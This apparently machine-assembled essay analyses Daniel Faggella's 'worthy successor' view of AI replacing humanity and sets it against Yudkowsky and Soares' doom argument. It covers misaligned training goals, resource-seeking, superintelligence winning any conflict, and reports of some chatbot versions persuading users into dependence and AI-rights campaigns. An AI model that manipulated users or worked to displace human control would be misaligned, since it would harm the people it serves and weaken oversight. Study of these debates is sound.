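# Daniel Faggella on AI Doomers and Pause Advocates

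## Faggella, the doomers and the pause advocates

Daniel Faggella is an American market researcher and podcast host. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, should eventually take humanity's place if it is good enough to deserve it. People who think AGI will probably kill or disempower humanity are called doomers, sometimes as an insult. The best known is the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Faggella agrees with Yudkowsky that an AGI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity. But he denies that human survival should be the final goal, something to want for its own sake.

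The labels in this debate describe different kinds of positions, and treating them as alternatives easily causes confusion. "Doomer" describes a forecast. A pause advocate campaigns for a policy of halting development of the most advanced AI until someone can show that it is safe. Effective accelerationists also favor a policy, faster development, and tend to regard talk of extinction as mass hysteria. A successionist makes a value judgment, that it would be good for AI to take humanity's place. One person can fit two or three of these labels at once, and Faggella comes close to doing so.

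### Faggella's public work

Faggella is the founder and head of research of Emerj, a firm that studies how businesses use AI. The journalist Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, credits him with interviewing nearly 1,000 AI leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024) covers both his philosophy and his interest in the AI industry. It is a long interview for the podcast of the nonprofit, which had called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments the year before. The first 45 minutes are about whether humanity should eventually create AGI at all and what would count as a worthy successor. The interview then turns to power between institutions, open-source AI, what drives and limits progress, and which industries are making progress with the technology.

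His own podcast is mostly about the first half of that list. On The Trajectory, Faggella promises "realpolitik" about AGI and the posthuman transition, where "posthuman" describes a mind or a future no longer centred on human beings as they now are. He set the show three questions: who the power players in AGI are and what their incentives are; which posthuman future is coming and which one people should aim for; and what we should do about it. Someone who wants no posthuman future might fairly object that the second question excludes their answer.

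The guests on The Trajectory include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the more prominent people warning about AI. The podcast's second series, "Worthy Successor", has run to at least 21 episodes. In the twelfth, Faggella interviewed the astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, who thinks of humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors. According to The Trajectory's summary, Rees thinks the true tragedy would be squandering the chance to seed a far more diverse future, not the loss of our species. So others share Faggella's way of thinking, including some outside Silicon Valley.

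In June 2025 he held a symposium, also called "Worthy Successor", which drew about 100 people to San Francisco on a Sunday afternoon. According to *Wired*'s report, carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella messaged the reporter beforehand that the event was about posthuman transition and not about "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, the venue was a $30 million mansion, and Faggella boasted on LinkedIn of founders whose companies were valued at $100 million to $5 billion. Explaining to *Wired* why he held the event, he said that people at the big labs know that AGI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it".

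One would expect a doomer to complain, as Faggella did, that the industry is silent about a danger. But he made that remark while hosting a party for the idea that AI should inherit the world.

A second symposium, by invitation only, followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* opens with a dissenter in the audience, former member of Congress Brad Carson, exclaiming that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing and that this option was still open. Faggella called him a brave man and joked that most people present would disagree with him, in "probably the only room in the country" where that was so. Faggella thus takes for granted that only a tiny minority of the public shares his view. Neither event is strong evidence that the view is common in the industry either, since the host chose the guests and supplied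 the glowing descriptions of them. Carson's presence also shows that not everyone who attended agreed with Faggella.

### What makes a successor worthy

The phrase on the invitations comes from Faggella's essay *A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI*. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer" that it, not humanity, "determine the future path of ...".

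The definition requires an AI to have both great capability and moral value. A hugely capable machine with no moral value fails, however thoroughly it outcompetes us. So does a kind machine of modest ability, because nobody would have grounds for handing it the future. Faggella thinks the two traits that matter most to moral value are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, by which he means the ability to keep evolving and producing new kinds of experience. Most of the AGIs that people might build would therefore not be worthy successors, so Faggella can dread an AGI that takes over the world without contradicting himself.

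Worthiness also differs from alignment, the usual aim of AI safety research, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend. An AGI that did only what its owners asked would be aligned, but on Faggella's account it would not be a successor of any kind. An unaligned AGI might in principle turn out to be worthy, though only by luck.

At least as important, the definition covers who decides the future of life but not whether any humans are around to see it. A worthy successor might look after us for a million years, or it might not. Critics tend to read human extinction into Faggella's definition. Vox, for instance, describes successionists as handing over the world even if this means humanity goes extinct. That fairly describes what they would accept, but accepting extinction is different from aiming for it.

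A more serious difficulty is the word "you". The test is whether you would gladly prefer the machine's rule to humanity's, and people will set very different standards for that. Carson would presumably set one that no machine could meet, while Rees, judging from his interview, would set a much lower one. The definition gives no way to settle such disagreements, or to check whether an actual AI meets the standard before it is in charge. These gaps hardly matter if the definition only describes what Faggella hopes for, but they would matter enormously if it were used to decide when to hand over control.

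The essay's subtitle also claims that the purpose of AGI is to produce such a being. Yudkowsky's allies and most pause advocates would reject that claim even if they found the concept clear. Faggella's reasons for it are part of the dispute over final goals.

### Yudkowsky, MIRI and PauseAI

Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who has argued for more than two decades that a machine much smarter than people, built with anything like current understanding, would most likely kill everyone. He founded the online forum LessWrong, where much of the modern debate about AI risk took shape. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title summarises their argument, which predicts extinction only if someone builds such a machine. The San Francisco venue Manny's described a scramble that has put humanity on a path to extinction in *Nate Soares*, its notice for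 a talk on the book, but added that it was not too late to change course.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and Soares now leads. For most of its history, its staff worked on the mathematics of alignment. They came to think this research would not succeed in time, and MIRI now puts most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to stop the race to superhuman AI.

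The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started the campaign group PauseAI in 2023. Its volunteers protest outside AI companies and lobby politicians for an international halt to training the most powerful systems. Members do not have to share Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster, since a fairly modest chance of extinction is enough to make a halt look sensible.

### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

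Faggella maps these camps on his Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, a three-by-three grid. One axis sorts people by the future they want as intelligent systems grow more powerful, and the other by the methods they would use to get there. He presented the matrix in early 2024 at a conference on "beneficial general intelligence" in Panama City. Calum Chace and David Wood, two British futurists, heard the talk and afterwards recorded an episode of London Futurists with him, *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024). In their introduction, they say that anyone who thinks the only choice is between accelerationists and doomers is missing a much wider set of options.

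The name includes the word "political" because Faggella expects what he calls a political singularity. London Futurists explain this as the moment when ordinary people come to see whether humanity should build a godlike AI, and under what conditions, as more important than any other political question. The two parts of that question correspond roughly to the two sides of the grid, since whether to build it is mostly a matter of what future you want, and the conditions are a matter of method.

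Some familiar groups have no single place on the grid because their method is clear but their goal is not. Effective accelerationists are at the permissive end on method, favoring free competition and as little government as possible, but their goals vary. Some want cheap energy, better medicine and richer human beings, while others would be delighted to see machines inherit the galaxy. PauseAI is at the restrictive end on method, but its goal is also hard to place, because a halt is compatible with almost any view of what should happen after it.

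Strictly speaking, doomers have no place on Faggella's grid, because the term describes what people expect and neither axis records that. In practice, expecting extinction pushes most people towards restrictive methods, which is why the public tends to treat "doomer" and "pause advocate" as synonyms. But the omission is a real gap in Faggella's scheme, and an awkward one for him because the forecast is what he and Yudkowsky have in common.

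Yudkowsky can be placed because he has said a great deal about both what he wants and what he fears. He favours an enforced international ban, which is about as restrictive as methods get. The future he wants is much less conservative than that method suggests, since he does not want people to stay as they are. Globaia lists him among the figures of extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, whose adherents recognised no natural limit to growth, intelligence or lifespan. A passage from his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, quoted at the head of a chapter in *Varieties of Doom*, describes a hopeful future in which humanity's descendants have spread from star to star and weep to learn that death ever existed. Fiction is weak evidence of a person's politics, but Yudkowsky has expressed similar hopes in his essays for most of his life.

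Faggella's goal places him at the posthuman end, but his method is harder to classify than his reputation implies. He told *Wired* that his group was, if anything, advocating for slower AI progress to make sure it was going in the right direction. Commentators who know only his goal tend to get both his method and his forecast wrong. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, contrasts Faggella with the doomers, who fear that AI will eradicate humanity, whereas Faggella supposedly sees in it something like a divine mandate. Shapiro takes the successionists' case seriously and says he once believed it. However, his contrast works only if all AIs are alike, and Faggella's definition of a worthy successor is meant to distinguish between them.

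People with different goals can therefore support the same policy. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI, include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. These groups are unlikely to agree on what a good world looks like two centuries from now, but they could still endorse the same text. Faggella could likewise back a slowdown alongside people who find his hopes appalling, and disagree with an accelerationist who shares all of those hopes but wants to achieve them by racing.

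Even people who share a goal on this grid may not want the same thing. The philosopher Émile Torres, a hostile critic of Silicon Valley's futurist movements, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label hides how many people in those movements want posthumans to take over. Torres says that most of them do, but that many still reject AI succession because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. They want an aligned superintelligence to help them merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres calls this outlook "pro-extinctionist". Its holders would surely dispute that description and say that humanity had grown up rather than died out.

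The distinction still holds without the label, and it fits Yudkowsky, who describes humanity's descendants travelling to the stars. Faggella seems not to mind where the posthumans come from. He mentions both AGI and the merger of people with machines when he describes his podcast, and he doesn't mention ancestry when he defines a worthy successor.

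## Where Faggella agrees that AGI could end humanity

Faggella stated the danger most plainly in a June 2025 remark to *Wired* about the big labs' silence. In *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, Tangermann quotes him as calling the labs "the people that know that AGI is likely to end humanity".

The sentence is mainly about the labs, but it implies that Faggella shares the forecast. He said that the labs "know" it, which suggests he thinks it true himself. If he had doubted it, he could have said that they fear it. He also said "likely", which is much stronger than "possible", and he referred to AGI in general, not only to unaligned AGI.

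His claim about the labs is less well supported. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly discussed the risk of extinction from AI when they signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call extinction likely, though, and perhaps Faggella meant that they avoid saying so. A company can admit to a risk more easily than to a probability above one half, especially when its leaders are, as Tangermann puts it, "billions of dollars deep in reassuring investors". Faggella may have grounds for thinking they privately believe the probability is that high, since he interviews people in the industry for a living, but his remark contains no evidence for it.

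Tangermann considered the whole discussion largely moot, because the language models of mid-2025 still failed at basic tasks. That objection has aged badly.

Faggella is alarmed about AGI, but not about every use of AI. In a podcast interview that TechTarget wrote up as *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he thought election deepfakes were probably less dangerous than people feared, and he wanted neither too much regulation nor too little.

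### What "end humanity" covers

Faggella's remark to *Wired* commits him to the view that AGI will probably end humanity, and therefore that it could. Thinking that it could requires only one plausible route to disaster. Someone might also hold the stronger view that any AGI will end humanity in time, however carefully people build it. Faggella gave no percentage or date, and "likely" could mean anything from just over 50% to near certainty.

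Faggella's statements about the long run stop short of claiming that any AGI will eventually end humanity, though they can sound that way. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark that Futurism repeats, that moral worth and the power to choose would not rest with "f*cking opposable thumbs" all the way to the heat death of the universe. The heat death is the state in which the universe has no usable energy left, perhaps 10^100 years from now. Saying that humans won't be in charge for all of that time is a weak claim, and Yudkowsky, who hopes for descendants scattered among the stars, could agree with it. The remark is also about moral worth and power, and humans could lose their special claim to both and still be alive.

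*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes a tweet by Faggella as an example of contempt for our species. Faggella wrote that "if it's dumb apes forever" then that is a stupid ending for life on Earth. He was judging one possible future without predicting it. He comes closer to a prediction in the standing description of his podcast, which states that AGI and the merger of people with machines "are going to radically expand the process of life beyond humanity". That sentence is unconditional, but it doesn't mention anyone dying.

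The word "end" is ambiguous here. When Yudkowsky says that AGI will end humanity, he means that everyone will die, probably within a short time of each other. Faggella also considers other endings. His conversation with Koetsier, for instance, covered "post-human bliss through advanced simulations", which might end humanity as we know it without killing anyone. If he meant something like that in June 2025, his agreement with the doomers is partly a matter of wording.

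Faggella probably meant something worse than bliss, because he was describing a fact that companies have a motive to hide, and he supported slower progress in the same interview. Doomers can reasonably count him as agreeing with them, although one sentence to a reporter is weak evidence of exactly how much he agrees.

### Yudkowsky's argument for doom

Faggella knows the doomers' case at first hand. He interviewed Yudkowsky for The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an episode in a series on governing AGI. The episode came out on 24 January 2025, according to The Trajectory's listing, two weeks after one with Connor Leahy called "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race". A guest list shows only whom a host takes seriously, of course. To see how far he agrees, it helps to take Yudkowsky's argument apart. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on four main claims:

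1. Engineers train advanced AI systems and do not design them.
2. The goals that come out of training need not be the ones the engineers intended.
3. Most goals, if a powerful enough system pursues them, leave no room for people.
4. When people and a much smarter system come into conflict, the system wins.

The claim about training is the least controversial. Engineers start with billions of numbers set more or less at random, run the system, score its output, and nudge each number in the direction that would have improved the score. After a huge number of repetitions they have a system that works, but they cannot read its numbers the way a programmer reads a program, so they cannot look up what it is aiming at. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing something. Faggella's remarks on extinction don't go into how engineers make AI, but nothing in his position conflicts with this account,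 and his worry about direction would make little sense if developers could write down the direction they wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show how goals can go wrong. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweet things helped them do so by leading them to ripe fruit, which gave them energy. People now buy sucralose, which is sweet but gives them practically no energy, even though they know what the taste was for. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful might come to pursue something that only accompanied helpfulness during training. The difference would show only once the AI had options it never had in training, and by then it might be too powerful to correct.

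Faggella needs to take this problem as seriously as Yudkowsky does, because it applies to his hope for a worthy successor as well as to the plan for a helpful AGI. Tangermann reports that speakers at Faggella's symposium said people should teach machines to pursue "the good". But if training cannot reliably produce an AI that cares about people, there is no obvious reason to expect it to reliably produce one that cares about the good. Teaching it to care about the good may well be harder, because people can at least complain when an AI treats them badly, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine has found the good or something that resembles it.

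Speakers at the symposium suggested that an AI might find deeper, universal values that humans have never grasped. Faggella said something similar when he invoked Spinoza and Nietzsche and urged humanity to look for undiscovered value in the universe. If a clever enough AI would discover what really matters and then act on it, mistakes in training would be less of a worry, since the AI would outgrow them.

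Doomers reject this because they accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, a brilliant mind might understand every moral theory and still want only to make paperclips. In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Aaronson calls the thesis "one of the crucial underpinnings" of the case for doom. He wants everyone to read the book, but he had also arranged to debate the thesis with Soares, so even the book's admirers don't all consider it settled.

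Faggella cannot reject the thesis outright. If intelligence always brought good values, every sufficiently intelligent AGI would have them, and there would be little reason to slow down to get the direction right. He could instead hold that greater intelligence makes good values more likely but doesn't guarantee them. He could then think disaster likely but be less sure of it than Yudkowsky is. He would also need to explain why intelligence has this effect, and citing Spinoza only begins to do so.

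The claim that most goals leave no room for people does not require the AI to hate anyone. Suppose someone gives a very capable AI a harmless-sounding task, such as finding, as fast as possible, a way to copy a human brain into a computer. Almost any plan for doing this goes better with more computers, more electricity and less interference. People use land, energy and materials that the AI could use, and they might switch it off or build a rival with other aims. The same reasoning applies to nearly any ambitious task. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI would care about us just enough to leave us a small corner of the world. They argue that even an AI with a preference for something rather like people would probably find better ways to satisfy it than keeping actual people.

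Faggella has used a comparison that supports this part of the argument, though he probably didn't mean it as a warning. Kulveit quotes him on a being "that is above man as man is above rodents", and lists the phrase among ideas that raise the moral standing of AI. Most people bear field mice no ill will, but builders still clear the fields where they live. If AGI is as far above us as we are above rodents, we should not expect it to make room for us unless its values lead it to do so.

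The comparison also more or less commits him to the view that AGI would win a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person playing the best chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict the result. They expect humanity to lose a fight with a superintelligence in a similar way, to methods that nobody had thought of. Faggella can hardly disagree, because his worthy successor is supposed to determine the future of life, and a machine that people could easily overrule could not do that.

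So nothing in Faggella's stated views requires him to reject any of the four claims, and his hopes for a successor depend on at least the last. He can still put lower odds on the conclusion. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the case as depending on unresolved questions, and even small doubts about each claim can add up. If someone gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. At 80% each, it falls to 41%, which is no longer "likely". To be 95% sure of the conclusion, one has to be nearly 99% sure of every claim. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how two people could accept the same argument and differ considerably in how alarmed they are.

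Yudkowsky is near the top of that range. Kraus recounts that on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", saying that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Faggella has said nothing this bleak about extinction.

### The unworthy successor

Yudkowsky's argument ends with everyone dead. Faggella also asks what would be left in charge. An AI could be good enough at strategy to destroy humanity and still lack both of the traits he values most, consciousness and the capacity to keep producing new kinds of experience, which would make it an unworthy successor in his view. Factories and probes might then spread from star to star with nobody in the universe to experience any of it.

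Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, which is not about Faggella, describes several ways this might happen. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, but existing AI systems have nothing like them, and it isn't clear that such minds need them. A population of AIs might also be more like a hive mind than a nation of individuals. Curiosity might partly survive, because almost any goal requires some of it. Even an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines. Art and music might not survive so easily.

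The paperclip example shows that Faggella has to mean more by growth than getting bigger and cleverer. Such an AI would learn, redesign itself and expand for billions of years, so in one sense it would never stop evolving. But its discoveries would all serve the same end, and if it was not conscious, they would add nothing to anyone's experience. Shapiro reports that Faggella uses the word "potentia" for what ought to carry on after us. Shapiro tentatively takes it to mean the spark of life, which an unworthy successor would put out.

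Doomers also recognize this danger. Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future that did not inherit human morals in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. But he also thinks billions of deaths would be terrible whether or not the future had worth, while Faggella's main concern is that the future would be empty of it.

It also gives him a reason of his own to fear a careless race. Companies compete to build systems that write code, answer questions and win customers. They gain little by making these systems conscious, and a conscious product might even be a nuisance, since its owners would have to ask whether they were mistreating it. The race may produce consciousness by accident if it comes with capability. Otherwise, the fastest developers will have no reason to stop and add it, even if they knew how.

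They also could not find out simply by asking the machine. Kulveit points out that developers often instruct their AIs to deny being conscious, while AI characters in less supervised settings gain followers by claiming that they are. Either answer might result from these pressures rather than the truth. Kulveit adds that some versions of ChatGPT 4o, a model that few people would want running the future, had already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. This is a difficulty for a definition that depends on whether people would gladly prefer the machine's rule to humanity's, because an unworthy but sufficiently persuasive AI could make them glad to hand over the future.

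Kulveit also accuses successionists of a bait and switch. He says they defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then welcome whichever form is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Many enthusiasts for an AGI race do seem to reason this way. The charge does not fit Faggella's remarks about danger and direction, since he thinks AGI will probably end humanity and wants developers to take more care over what replaces it.

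A bad outcome would also be very hard to undo. If an unworthy AGI took over first, a worthy successor would need computers, energy and materials to replace it, and the AGI already in control would have uses for all of them. It would have the same reasons to prevent a rival mind from arising as it had to get rid of us.

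## Should human survival be the final goal?

If engineers could build any kind of AGI they liked, nobody would have to fear an unworthy one taking over by accident, but people would still have to decide what to build. Faggella thinks an AGI that kept people safe and served them forever would be a poor use of that power.

### The case for a successor

Faggella argues from evolution, telling Koetsier that humanity "bubbled up from fish with legs" and, before that, from amino acids. A person's life is much richer than anything an amino acid undergoes, and he presumes that there is as much richness still above us as there is between amino acids and us. Anyone who is glad that evolution didn't stop at fish already accepts that new kinds of mind can be better than old ones, and it would be a strange coincidence if ours were already the best possible kind.

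Faggella calls his goal ascension. It contrasts with preservation, which forbids anything that goes beyond present-day humanity, and with progression, which allows brain implants and even strong AI as long as people stay at the centre. To convey what ascension might offer, he imagines a computer the size of a sugar cube in which someone lives through a trillion years of bliss in about six hours of Earth time. The figures are fanciful. But if experiences matter, and machines could have far more and far better ones than eight billion people can, an AI that only ever serves people limits the future to what people can enjoy.

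Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar but more sober case for handing decisions to AIs that are willing to revise their values after careful philosophy. It argues that a world that locked in roughly today's values would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. If someone in 1700 had built the respectable opinions of the time into an all-powerful machine, they would have made slavery permanent, and we have no good reason to think our own opinions are free of comparable mistakes.

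Faggella was blunter at the New York symposium where, according to Vox, he said that people could ask questions that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", or they could ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe, to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and suggested that there might be better torches.

The argument is weakest at the word "presumably". Evolution also produced tapeworms, which have no gut although their ancestors did, so later forms of life aren't necessarily richer. The history of life supports the claim that greater minds are possible, but not the claim that the next ones will be greater in the way that matters. Faggella accepts this, which is why he sets conditions. He told Koetsier that he doesn't expect running the first thing that resembles strong AI on a vast number of chips to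 automatically produce a worthy successor.

Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* recounts the two conditions, consciousness and autopoiesis. Faggella requires consciousness because of the flame itself, which he describes as the capacity for experience and moral value. He requires autopoiesis, the capacity to keep producing new kinds of experience, because of his account of the history of life. A being that reached some pleasant state and stayed there would be another place to stop, like the fish. If the sugar cube replayed one blissful afternoon for a trillion years, it would be conscious but would presumably fail this test. Faggella calls the whole outlook "axiological cosmism", which means designing successors that can uncover new kinds of meaning and value.

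Sutner and Ajao, the hosts of TechTarget's AI podcast, quote Faggella defining a worthy successor as having more capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity". If "subsequently" means that moral value follows from capability, a sufficiently capable paperclip maximiser would qualify, and consciousness would not need to be a separate condition. He more likely means that capability is necessary for great moral value but not sufficient, since his warnings about unworthy AGI would otherwise make no sense.

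### What Yudkowsky and Soares want

Faggella names nobody in his remark about chromosomes, as Vox reports it, though it is natural to hear it as a description of the doomers, who talk about human extinction more than anyone else does. But coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what an AI should ultimately aim at, doesn't mention chromosomes or require people to stay as they are.

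Suppose a man asks for the box on the left because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in the box on the right. Giving him the left box would satisfy his request but not his wish. An AI that extrapolated his volition would correct that error and then deeper ones, working out what he would want if he had more facts, more time to think and more of the character he wishes he had. Yudkowsky describes the result as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The AI would do this for everybody and act where the results agreed, which is the "coherent" part. Where the results conflicted, it would not impose one side's answer.

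So the proposal doesn't preserve present-day morals or guarantee that humans stay in charge. If people would choose on reflection to hand the universe to greater minds, the AI would help them do it, so Faggella's successor is one possible result of the doomers' ideal AI. If people would refuse even on reflection, Faggella has to explain why he is right and a better-informed humanity is wrong. His talk of undiscovered value suggests an answer, that some goods lie beyond the reach of human reflection. But then it's hard to see what grounds he, as a human, could have for aiming at them.

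Coherent extrapolated volition has serious problems of its own. People's wishes might never converge, however long they thought, and someone whose faith teaches contentment may object to having their wishes idealised. Yudkowsky also holds that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future. If so, slight differences between two people's extrapolated values could matter just as much, and it is unclear whose values count as right. By 2022 he no longer thought anyone could make the proposal work in the time available, though it remains a good statement of what he wants.

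In an essay expanded by his colleague Rob Bensinger, Soares argues that a wonderful future needs superintelligent AI, but that superintelligent AI is nowhere near enough to produce one. He wants human values to mature. He also wants people to build sentient minds in silicon with desires and joys unlike ours, and to have children whose goals would baffle him. He thinks nothing humanity could do now matters more than creating "a wondrously strange universe of posthuman minds", a goal Faggella could endorse.

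Soares also thinks permanently giving up superintelligence would be a catastrophe. He thinks such a future would be orders of magnitude worse than one with fully aligned superintelligence, partly because unaided human brains are too limited to find most of what is worth doing. His rough gut feeling, at odds of four to one, is that aliens or their machines would eventually overpower a humanity that never built superintelligence.

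Soares rejects the idea that a good future will follow from building something clever. He denies that any standard of value exists apart from minds that hold it. When people judge human morality to be narrow or cruel, they rely on other values they hold, such as fairness and sympathy for strangers. Delight in strange minds is also one of those values, and an AI from a careless training run would probably lack it. Soares expects such an AI to do worse than a random alien species would, because evolved aliens might have come to care about others for some of the same reasons we did.

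He also expects it to be empty. If someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, Soares thinks there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. To show that something can steer the world without having experiences, he describes a time machine that takes random actions, checks whether the future is full of paperclips, and if not, resets time and tries again. Anyone watching the final run would see it build factories, defend them and spread through space, apparently with great cunning, though nothing in it thinks or feels. The example proves that this is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it would be true of machines that have to think. Soares admits that his estimate rests on ideas about consciousness that he doesn't set out in the essay.

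So the remark about chromosomes is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares. It better fits Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher and friend of Faggella's. Faggella told Koetsier that Yampolskiy thinks value in a posthuman mind doesn't count, even if that mind were as far beyond us as we are beyond earthworms.

The mistake is understandable, however. *Positive visions for AI* says that the AI safety movement began on a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others were aiming for an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe. As the danger began to seem close, doomers concentrated on avoiding extinction and said less about what they hoped for afterwards. Someone who knows only their campaign against extinction could easily think survival was the whole aim.

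Soares is, if anything, more permissive about consciousness than Faggella, who has already made it a condition. Soares thinks it plausible that people would, on reflection, be glad to share the universe with a civilisation of weird aliens who felt nothing but had a rich culture and made good conversation. He doesn't want anyone to settle now which beings matter morally.

### Four futures compared

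The futures here are ranked from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), leaving aside how likely each one is. Each future is permanent. "Rich" means conscious, varied and still developing, and "empty" means capable but without conscious experience.

| Future | Faggella | Soares | Someone who wants humanity kept as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich AI minds alongside humans | 1, perhaps tied (inferred) | 1 | 2 (inferred) |
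| Rich AI minds and no humans | 2, perhaps tied for 1 (inferred) | 2 or 3 (inferred) | 3, perhaps tied with the empty future (inferred) |
| Humans with no AGI | 3 (inferred) | 2 or 3 (inferred) | 1 |
| Empty AI and no humans | 4 (inferred) | 4 | 4, perhaps tied (inferred) |

Faggella told Koetsier that the blooming of ascension would be "the great moral good", so the two rich futures rank at the top for him. His definition of a worthy successor doesn't favour getting rid of people, so he has no evident reason to prefer the rich future without them. If he means what he says about the flame, he must rank the empty future last. The top rank in the third column is true by definition, and the possible tie at the bottom reflects the view Faggella attributes to Yampolskiy.

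Soares is explicit about the extreme cases but not about those in between. He leans, without much confidence, towards having humans of limited intelligence, rather than random aliens, in charge of the same stars. His answer might change for AIs with rich minds that had inherited human sympathies.

Yudkowsky has addressed that comparison in speaking to Faggella. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes him discussing superintelligences that care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun. He said that if sacrificing humanity were the only way to produce them, and "a reliable way" to do so, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." He added that this is not the choice we face, but he sides with Faggella on the pair of futures that would seem to divide a doomer from a successionist most sharply.

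The word "reliable" is important there. Suppose someone values humans with no AGI at 1, rich AI minds at 1,000 and the empty future at 0. A gamble with a 1% chance of rich minds and a 99% chance of emptiness has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. That is ten times the value of keeping humanity safe, so this person should take the gamble, even though it will almost certainly kill everyone for nothing. Nobody in the debate has proposed these numbers, but the example shows how a ranking like Faggella's could justify recklessness if the only options were to take the gamble now or never. He avoids that conclusion by wanting to improve the odds first, and he told Koetsier that it might make sense to stay for a while with a goal that keeps humanity at the core.

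### Whether anyone could recognise worth in advance

Improving the odds requires some way to tell a rich mind from an empty one before it is in charge. Soares explains why watching its behaviour may not be enough. Suppose people silently say "I sneezed" after every sneeze, and that this remark is what matters morally. Dogs sneeze for the same bodily reasons, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they also make the remark, because the remark has different causes from the sneeze. Similarly, an AI could talk about its joys as we do without feeling any.

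At Faggella's San Francisco symposium, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned about creating AI without understanding consciousness, according to Today's General Counsel. Faggella has responded by asking people what they would look for. The notes to his *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, an interview with the AI researcher Joscha Bach, describe the series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". A list of desirable traits is a reasonable start, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether an AI has them. Yudkowsky and Soares also lack such a test, and they would need one for any AI meant to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes.

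### Who decides for everyone

Carson objected in New York that there is an option in which AI is just a tool. Faggella replied that Carson was brave to say so in that room, which was friendly but didn't answer the point. He has come closer to answering it elsewhere, telling Sutner and Ajao that once AGI arrives, humanity will most likely "fade out" before long. He said people won't have much control over it, though they might arrange "a nice way of bowing out". If Faggella is right, the option Carson described won't last.

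But that is a forecast, and Carson was talking about what he wants. If people can keep AI as a tool, Faggella needs to show that they shouldn't. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that they can, by closing off uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other forms of AI. But it also speaks of not supplanting humanity "at least for a while!", which leaves room for an eventual successor.

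A further problem is consent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, discussing a different gamble with superintelligence, said that ordinary people should at least be "asked for permission before we set the world on fire". A reader replied that most decisions in history went ahead without a vote, which is true, but few of them were irreversible for the entire species. Vox reports that a biologist at the New York gathering wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of people would make it through, which would give the people left out good reason to want a say.

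Faggella's definition gives them none. Coherent extrapolated volition does better because it counts everyone, but it relies on the AI's calculation of what people would want, and nobody gets to vote on that calculation. Someone who has refused something may still object to it even if the AI calculates that a wiser version of him would agree.

Vox makes a deeper version of Carson's complaint. When successionists speak of a more valuable species, Vox asks to whom it is more valuable, since value is always value to someone and "we're valuable to us". Soares starts from nearly the same premise. Neither version quite defeats Faggella, because a conscious successor would also be someone, and its life would have value to it. Vox's argument rests mainly on a further claim, that beings who don't exist yet cannot require us to make way for them. That claim is plausible, and most people would accept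 it.

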